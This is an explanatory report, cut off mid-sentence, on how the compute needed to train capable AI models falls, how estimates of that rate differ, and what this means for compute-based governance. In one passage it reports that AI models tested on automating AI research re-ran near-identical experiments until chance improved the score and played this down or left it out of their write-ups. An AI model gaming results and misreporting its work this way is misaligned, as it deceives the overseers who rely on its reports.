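# How cheaper training of capable AI models changes the risks of deploying them

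## What it means for training to need less compute, and why that bears on risk

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. The weights start out random. During training, a computer processes a huge body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Training the most capable models takes so much arithmetic, on such expensive chips, that few organisations can pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

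The cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls quickly. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer operations, and chips get cheaper, so others can train a model that only a handful of companies could have trained a few years earlier. This is welcome for most uses of AI, but it affects risk because some models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Governments base much of their response to such capabilities on the assumption that anyone who builds a very capable model must spend a lot of money on a lot of chips.

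### Training, inference and deployment

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Because training compute is a total rather than a speed, a small cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many FLOP as a large one running for a month. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

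In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns broad knowledge, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Pre-training used to account for nearly all of the computation, 90 to 99% when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Post-training has since become a much more important source of new abilities.

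Inference is running a finished model to get an answer or have it carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training did, but popular products produce billions of answers, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) judged that most AI compute already went to inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train and only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. This matters a good deal for safety, because the high cost of training holds back people who want to build a model but does very little to hold back people who already have a copy of one.

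Using more compute at inference can also add ability. Reasoning systems produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have more compute for those steps. Training compute is therefore an incomplete guide to what a system can do.

Deployment means putting a model to use. A company can offer the model to the public or to business customers through a website or a programming interface, while keeping the weights on its own machines. It can then watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company can also use a model internally, for its own staff and research, and outsiders may learn very little about that. Internal use still counts as deployment when assessing risk because, as Barnett notes, a model able to automate AI research could speed up the field through inference alone, without any public release. Finally, a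 developer can publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. The safeguards on such an open-weight model are easier to remove, its users are harder to monitor, and nobody can recall it.

### Two reasons why the cost falls

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the falling cost of training into two parts. The first is the price of hardware, measured by how many operations a dollar buys. They report that this number doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021 for processors common in machine learning, and that number formats with fewer digits brought further gains of up to tenfold.

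The other part is algorithmic efficiency, which is how well a model performs for a given amount of training compute. It improves when researchers find a better network design or training procedure. By convention it also includes gains from better data, because a model trained on cleaner or more relevant text needs fewer operations to reach the same level. Some of that text now comes from stronger models, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, considers the usual phrase "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer because it includes these gains from data.

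The two parts fit together in a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h turns this money into a number of operations, and f_a turns the operations into performance, p. Both functions rise over time, so each year the same money buys more operations, and the same number of operations produces more performance. Together they determine compute efficiency, which is the performance that a given sum of money buys. The formula assumes that the developer has enough data and has engineers who can manage a large training run. Pilz and colleagues say that access to chips does not guarantee a powerful model.

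Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dollar buys 10^18 operations and a company spends $10 million, which gives it 10^25 FLOP. Two years later a dollar buys twice as many operations, and better algorithms and data allow each operation to achieve what three did before. The same $10 million now buys 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which do the work of 6 × 10^25 at the old efficiency. That last figure is the company's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of hardware, with better algorithms having the effect of a larger fleet of chips.

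A second developer that only wants to match the company's first model now needs a sixth of the money, about $1.7 million, and a third of the operations, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same result therefore costs less (the access effect), and the company's original budget can achieve more (the performance effect). These two effects alone don't establish whether small or large developers gain more. Cheaper chips reduced the second developer's bill but not the number of operations, which only algorithmic efficiency lowers.

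In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute in the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied an earlier finding, that the compute used in these runs had grown 300,000-fold, by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years. They called the estimate speculative, with good reason, because the factor of 25 came from a modest image-recognition task and they applied it to the biggest experiments of the day, in other fields. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, which Epoch AI calls an oversimplification. Epoch AI's own best guess is that efficiency now improves tenfold per year, with a plausible range from two to fifty.

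### What two old measurements found

Image recognition offers the clearest historical record, because researchers used the same test for many years. The test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), the lowest cost of training a system to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.60 in 2021, a drop of more than 99%. (The text gives this as a factor of 223, but the dollar figures work out to about 242.)

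Those figures are in dollars, so they combine the effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Hernandez and Brown counted the operations needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet scored 79.1% on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained newer designs to that accuracy, then multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet, used 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It needed about four passes through the data instead of 90, and each pass took half as many operations. Over the same seven years, hardware improving at the pace of the original Moore's law would have brought an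 11-fold gain.

Another comparison by Hernandez and Brown, at an accuracy of about 93%, shows that the dollar cost of training can fall much faster than the number of operations. The operations needed to reach that accuracy fell roughly tenfold in four years. The cost fell 184-fold in less time, from $2,323 to $12.60, as entrants in a public contest competed to reduce it. Part of the difference comes from faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better-organised training runs that leave less of the chips' capacity idle.

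The 44-fold figure could be too high or too low. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. But the method only measures gains made after a model first reached AlexNet's accuracy, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this omission has the larger effect.

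Neither measurement includes failed experiments or the research that produced the better design, because both cover only a final training run. A developer can skip most of that work only by copying a published recipe.

### Performance is not capability

In the formula above, p stands for something a computer can score directly, such as the share of photographs a model labels correctly. For a language model, the usual score is its prediction error on text that was not in its training data. Researchers often express this error as perplexity, and lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model typically gave the word that came next a probability of one in eight.

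Capability is what the model can do in the world, such as write a working program or find the flaw in somebody else's. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from performance because performance improves smoothly as compute grows, while a capability may appear suddenly, at a level of performance that nobody predicted. The formula can therefore be used to estimate how much less compute it now takes to reach a certain prediction error, but not the prediction error at which a model starts to be useful to someone who wants to attack a power grid.

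This distinction has recently begun to matter in practice for the largest developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that perplexity serve as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards, and published the company's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that the error of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. No one knows how to convert this striking change in performance into a change in capability.

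In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) values prediction error as a research tool but observes that it depends only on pre-training and not on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same prediction error can therefore differ widely in what they can do. Capability tests are also limited, because a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards.

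### What expensive training has done for safety

High training costs have helped contain the risks of AI in three ways, although nobody designed them to. Most obviously, they have kept the number of builders small. When a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a government that wants to know about the most capable systems needs to talk to only a few companies. Sastry and colleagues stress that chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas algorithms, data and finished models are easy to copy.

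Expensive training was also hard to hide. A run on thousands of advanced chips needs a data centre and a large supply of electricity. Relatively few large data centres still hold most of the world's AI computing power, according to Barnett, and a small number of factories make nearly all of the high-end chips. An authority looking for large training runs could at least start with those data centres and factories.

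Training compute also gave lawmakers a number to write into rules. Developers can calculate it before a run begins, when there is no model yet to test, and others can check it afterwards. The EU adopted a compute threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. Compute was a reasonable stand-in for capability as long as more of it reliably meant a stronger model, but Epoch AI finds that this link has been steadily breaking down.

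Cheaper hardware and better algorithms can weaken these effects to different degrees. If chips fall in price, more people can afford a training run, but the run takes as many operations as before, so a legal limit in FLOP still applies to it. A more efficient algorithm reduces the cost, the number of chips and the number of operations. According to Barnett, if such gains continued without limit, a single consumer graphics card would eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments could then probably no longer control AI by controlling compute.

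## How fast the compute requirement falls, and why estimates differ

The faster the compute requirement falls, the sooner a small cluster of chips could train a model that today needs a large data centre. Researchers usually express the pace as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability drops to a third in twelve months, so it halves roughly every 7.6 months. At 10× a year it halves every 3.6 months, and at 60× every two months. (The halving time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log r, where r is the yearly factor.) These differences are large compared with the time it takes to make laws. A hundredfold fall takes a little over four years at 3×, two years at 10×, and less than fourteen months at 60×.

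Published estimates span this whole range, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have used the same name for different quantities.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's level of ability. Anyone with the release dates, test scores and training compute of enough models can measure it directly. It is the more relevant rate for the spread of dangerous capabilities because it describes how much compute every developer after the first needs.

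Progress at the frontier is harder to measure. It is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods and data, given the compute their developers have. Measuring it directly would require knowing what 2012 methods would have achieved with a modern compute budget, and nobody ran that experiment in 2012. Researchers instead train a family of small models with old methods and extrapolate the results to larger scales.

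Catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower can learn from the leading model through distillation and knows from the start that the goal is reachable. Distillation helps the leader much less. As Epoch AI points out, if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets others match the resulting model with less compute, but it doesn't improve the best result achievable with 10^25 FLOP. On the other hand, extra compute may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make better methods matter more there than anywhere else.

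### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

One way to measure catch-up progress is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and see how quickly their compute falls over time. Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.)

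Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. He set a threshold at every fifth point on the index and, for each one, fitted a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope of each line gives the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. The average slope, weighted toward thresholds with more models, gave 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The median slope gave 16×.

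Each of these trend lines is fitted to only two to eight models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. At 45 points on the index, the compute requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, and at 50 points only about twofold. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models falls by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, a year, which nobody takes for a real rate of progress.

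The example also shows a bias in the method. If the first developer to reach a level used compute wastefully, the trend line starts too high, and the next competent developer's result looks like a breakthrough. One critic argued that two such models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the 60× figure. Many people in the field believe their developers used large amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that removing only two models had moved the average quite a lot.

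The remaining disagreement between Scher and the critic was small. Both accepted that 3× a year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

Gaps and errors in the data can push the estimate either way. Several leading developers don't publish their training compute, so some of the most efficient models are missing, which probably makes progress look slower than it was. Early weak models are missing too, which can make progress look faster. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although models trained with less compute had almost certainly passed the lower marks before it. Errors in the compute figures also matter more than usual, because the method selects whichever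 model appears to have used the least compute. In early versions of the analysis, mistaken entries for a couple of models pushed the result to around 200× a year.

Two other problems probably make the estimates too high. Developers tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which improves their scores but uses compute that isn't counted as training compute. Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it generated so much more text per answer that it cost more to use, despite being smaller. Scher doesn't think this undermines the result, since the cost of running a model on a dangerous task is usually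 small next to a serious attacker's budget. That seems right for a single software exploit, but less clear for work that needs thousands of attempts.

### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to write down an equation that relates compute, time and performance, and to find the values that best fit a large set of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, uses a simple version:

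C = k × log(F) + b

C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The logarithm is base 10, so k is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. Dividing the rise in b over time by k gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have raised the score by the same amount.

Suppose that tenfold more compute adds 10 points, and that models trained with the same compute score 10 points higher each year. Better methods then reduce the compute needed for a given score tenfold each year. If tenfold more compute adds only 5 points, the same yearly gain implies a hundredfold reduction. The estimate therefore depends on k, the gain from additional compute, and there is little data for measuring it. To isolate k, researchers need models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Ho and colleagues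 had twelve, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. Their main approach gave a reduction of 6× a year, with intervals that ran from 2× to 50× depending on the model family. Another way of fitting the same equation gave 20×.

Ho and colleagues left models they knew to be distilled out of their main analysis, to measure what a training run achieves by itself. Scher included them. Including them makes sense for estimating how cheaply a rival could match an existing model, since the rival is free to use distillation. The two estimates therefore measure different things, and the lower one isn't simply a more careful version of the higher one.

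*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate, that the compute requirement falls about 3× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it is best read as a historical rate. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, calls "clearly false". The economist Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption matters because a developer with enough money for a large training run may also have better methods, and it is hard to tell statistically which of the two made its models good. Correcting for this could raise or lower the estimate substantially, and Ho concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

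### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time of central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× (95% interval 1.5× to 64×) | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× (95% interval 2× to 40×) | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pre-training, without known distilled models | 6× (95% intervals from 2× to 50×) | 4.6 months |
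| MIRI, measured trend | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 3 to 2 months |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Catch-up progress over the following year | 20× (80% interval 2× to 200×) | 2.8 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | All training compute, including post-training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |

MIRI's overall judgement is well below its own 60× figure because Scher gave weight to the older literature as well as the new trend. Epoch AI's figure is also a judgement. None of the underlying studies fully captures improvements in post-training, since developers publish very little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI also estimates that the early move to reasoning models reduced the training compute needed to reach a given score on science and mathematics tests roughly tenfold, but made answers more expensive to produce.

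Comparisons between individual models give lower estimates. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the compute requirement falls by a factor of two to five each year. Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

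The evidence suggests that the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, and that in recent years it has probably fallen faster than the familiar 3× a year. The estimates are too uncertain to plan around an exact rate, so a policy that works at 3× a year but fails at 20× relies on an assumption that nobody can currently defend.

### Large training runs gained far more than small ones

Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3 to ask where the measured efficiency gains could have come from. The two models came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed to match a given model fell 10× a year, it would have fallen about a millionfold in that time. Yet both are Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and the changes between them don't look like a millionfold improvement.

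In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. For each innovation, they asked how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. If the old method uses compute C and the new one gets the same result with C ÷ f(C), the innovation reduces compute by a factor of f(C). Earlier studies had treated this factor as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues allowed it to vary with C.

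They first ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. In a small Transformer, they swapped out activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation methods, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, and measured the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer itself, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so estimating total savings by multiplying published improvements will give too high a figure.

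For innovations they couldn't test well, they used estimates from the literature. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, reduce the compute needed by about 2×. They estimate a gain of up to 3× from better data and about 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into units, and regard both figures as very uncertain. With these included, the total reaches about 76×, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

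Their explanation is that a few innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. To test this, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. It reads text one piece at a time, while a Transformer compares all parts of a passage at once. Prediction error falls as compute grows in both designs, but it falls faster in the Transformer, so the gap widens. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at a fairly high level of error, and 29 times less at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. An earlier version of the paper gave these figures as 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

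Such a gap can become very large. Suppose the avoidable part of the error shrinks with compute C in proportion to C^−0.06 for the old design and C^−0.09 for the new one. These exponents are illustrative but about the right size. The saving then grows as C^(1 − 0.06/0.09), the cube root of compute. Each thousandfold increase in compute therefore makes the saving ten times larger, even without any new inventions.

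Another improvement whose benefit depends on scale is a better division of compute between model size and training data. A 2020 recipe by Jared Kaplan and colleagues favoured bigger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes give similar results in small runs, which is partly why the mistake went unnoticed, but the older one wastes more compute as runs get larger.

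Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352× reduction in compute, the Chinchilla recipe for 3.7×, and everything that doesn't depend on scale for 2.6×. Together these come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

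Gundlach and colleagues lowered their total from 6,930×, in the abstract they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, to 3,360× in a later version. The figure they set out to explain is about 6.5 times the later total. The share that depends on scale barely changed between the two versions.

### How much weight the finding can bear

Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTM experiments at less than 10^17 FLOP and drew conclusions about runs some 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI describes an earlier version of this extrapolation as heroic. A small error in either exponent would change the answer a lot, but the two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain when the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage because engineers have spent years learning to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for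 LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

Other work supports this, at least for the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues (2025), who also distinguish improvements that depend on compute from those that don't, found savings of about 1.7× for individual components such as rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) and layer normalisation. They estimated that moving from LSTMs to Transformers saved 20× to 50× for runs of around 10^19 FLOP. For the compute levels of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues estimate 77×, and the earlier statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues was 60×. These Transformer estimates are fairly close for such different methods, and all are far above what Gundlach and colleagues found in their smallest experiments.

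If the finding holds, small training runs have benefited much less from better algorithms than the headline rates imply. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved efficiency by perhaps 20 times over a decade, while Moore's law alone would have made hardware about 32 times better. The cost of training a small model would then have fallen more because of cheaper chips than because of better algorithms, contrary to the usual account.

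The measured rate of progress would also depend on the model used for comparison. For a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM of equal performance, simply because each model is larger than the last. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the yearly improvement is zero. It would be a mistake to forecast from the 63% figure that a fixed, modest budget will buy 63% more each year.

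### Better data as the main cause

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge argues instead that the missing gains came mostly from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter their text heavily, choose it to suit the tasks they care about, and have models write a good deal of it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion.

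Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. Prediction error can't be used to compare models trained on different text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

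Patel and Han found that switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute requirement by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. This is well short of the factor of 44 that comes from multiplying the two separate reductions. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues showed a similar shortfall.

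It is also about half the yearly rate in the older statistical estimate. Patel and Han suggest several reasons. Their runs were too small to show scale-dependent improvements, and the public recipes and text they used may not have been the best available. They also left out synthetic data, and the results might have been different on a test of coding or problem-solving, where different training data might have worked better.

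They warn against concluding that work on model design was wasted. Many design changes make it possible to train very large models by keeping the run stable or preventing the chips from running out of memory, and measuring the compute saved at small scale doesn't capture this benefit. Careful filtering may also matter less for a large model, which can absorb some poor text and needs an enormous amount of text overall. So the result is good evidence about models small enough for a university to train, but weaker evidence about frontier models.

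The two explanations are compatible. Better data could itself help larger models more, but neither set of experiments was big enough to test this. Epoch AI thinks both play an important part but isn't sure that together they account for the measured total. It leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent progress, because capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute hardly grew, and scale-dependent improvements add little when scale barely increases.

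The balance between data and scale affects how far catch-up progress can go. If most of the saving came from better data, a small developer can get much of the benefit straight away by downloading a good collection of text, but if most of it came from scale, the developer would need a larger budget to get the same saving. However, most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from a single web archive, and the gains from choosing more carefully among the same pages are limited.

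### Whether AI will make the requirement fall faster

AI models now help with the research that produces these gains. Between August and October 2026, staff from the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much this help speeds up work at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

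METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so the pace on messier work may differ.

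The result depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but argues that this reading no longer fits when the internal models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

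These figures measure how fast one company's best models improve, and don't directly measure how much less compute a follower needs. But they do suggest a large change in efficiency, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their rate of increase can require a much larger change in yearly efficiency growth. In an invented example, training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 12×. For scores to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 12 × 12, or 144×, a year. If training compute still grew 4× a year, efficiency would have to grow 36×.

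It is less clear how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's tentative guess is about 80%, although it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI caused less than half. Research needs compute for experiments as well as people or AI systems to design them, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of that compute. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.46. It doubles only if the compute for experiments doubles as well. Compute for experiments is separate from the compute used to train the finished model, so the argument doesn't conflict with what METR ruled out.

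Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to coincide with a change of method, the introduction of the first reasoning models in 2024.

A test by Epoch AI gives a more modest picture of what AI can do alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a new post-training method. Their results were compared with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen this technique. Sol recovered 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, or 35% on a generous reading, mostly by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.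 Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and they played this down or left it out of their write-ups.

Newer models' training data probably included descriptions of the human technique, but the models still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reconstruction that its output didn't identify as one. Owen and Bye take this to mean that carrying out ideas remains an obstacle, as well as coming up with them. They add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

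Epoch AI tested whether a model could complete a research project on a single post-training problem by itself. METR looked at a company where people choose the problems, check the results and hand over a growing share of the work. AI can make such a company much faster long before it can replace the people in it, so the poor results in Epoch AI's study are no reason to doubt the acceleration in METR's. The poor results do suggest that, for the models Epoch AI tested, much of the benefit depended on skilled researchers catching the mistakes.

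How far the acceleration can go depends partly on the earlier dispute about causes. Improving a collection of text mostly means trying many filters and measuring which ones help, and Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do a lot of this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an AI-driven acceleration without stopping it. Scale-dependent improvements are harder to speed up, because small experiments may not show their value and getting the full saving takes a large training run, however many AI researchers a company has. For this reason, Epoch AI now considers a runaway acceleration from better software alone less likely than it did before, but still possible.

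A faster pace at one company also may not reach everyone else at once. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect what METR quotes the company as calling "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". While such methods stay secret, the leader's training becomes more efficient, and followers have to find the same savings themselves or get them indirectly from the outputs of the leader's models.

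## Who gains when training gets cheaper: small builders or the largest ones

Cheaper training helps small developers match older models and helps the largest companies build better ones, and it isn't obvious which group gains more. Most theory on this grew out of an earlier question about data.

### From data to compute

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if machine-learning systems needed fewer examples to learn from. They found it only partly true that this would hurt the big technology companies, which own more data than anyone else.

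Tucker and colleagues write a system's performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d. More data always helps, but beyond some point each addition helps less than the one before. A more efficient method has the same effect as a larger dataset, so a developer with d examples now gets f(g(d)), where g(d) is bigger than d. The same examples therefore give better performance (the performance effect), and reaching the old performance takes fewer examples (the access effect). They give deepfakes as a case where access matters. A method that needed thousands of hours of video of its victim would do little damage, but one recent system needed as few as 32 frames.

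A new training method narrows the relative gap between small and large developers if it adds the same amount to each one's effective data, but not if it multiplies that data by the same factor. Suppose one developer has 1 million examples and another has 100 million. If a method doubles the value of each example, the larger developer still has the equivalent of 100 times as much data. If it instead gives each developer the equivalent of 10 million extra examples, they have 11 million and 110 million, so the larger one has only 10 times as much. Tucker and colleagues suggest that transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned from other data, works in this additive way. Distillation may have a similar effect on compute, since it helps followers much more than the leader.

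### Three builders and one dangerous capability

Pilz and colleagues apply this reasoning to compute, replacing data with money spent on training. They imagine three kinds of builder. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a smaller AI company, invests significantly without trying to lead. A compute-limited actor might be an academic group or a single person. They assume that each builder's budget stays the same from year to year, and that a model gains some dangerous ability, Capability X, once its performance passes a fixed level.

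At first, none of the three can reach that level. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor can afford to reach it first, then the secondary actor, and later the individual. Meanwhile, the large investor has advanced further. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account by Heim and Pilz, the leader has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary actor reaches Capability X.

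If the model is right, the largest spenders will usually be the first to build systems with new dangerous abilities, so what they test for and whom they tell matter a great deal. The model also implies that each ability will spread even if they never release the system, because others will eventually train their own. Heim and Pilz call the time between the first system and those later ones a critical period.

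This order has exceptions. AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structure, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Someone far from the frontier could therefore train a dangerous specialised biological model. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a leader may build a system with Capability X without noticing, and outsiders may then discover the capability first.

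### How long a smaller builder waits

The model gives an order but no dates. To get dates, let C be the compute used for today's leading model, and suppose a smaller builder can afford C ÷ k. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is C ÷ r^t. The smaller builder can match today's leader once r^t = k, so the wait in years is:
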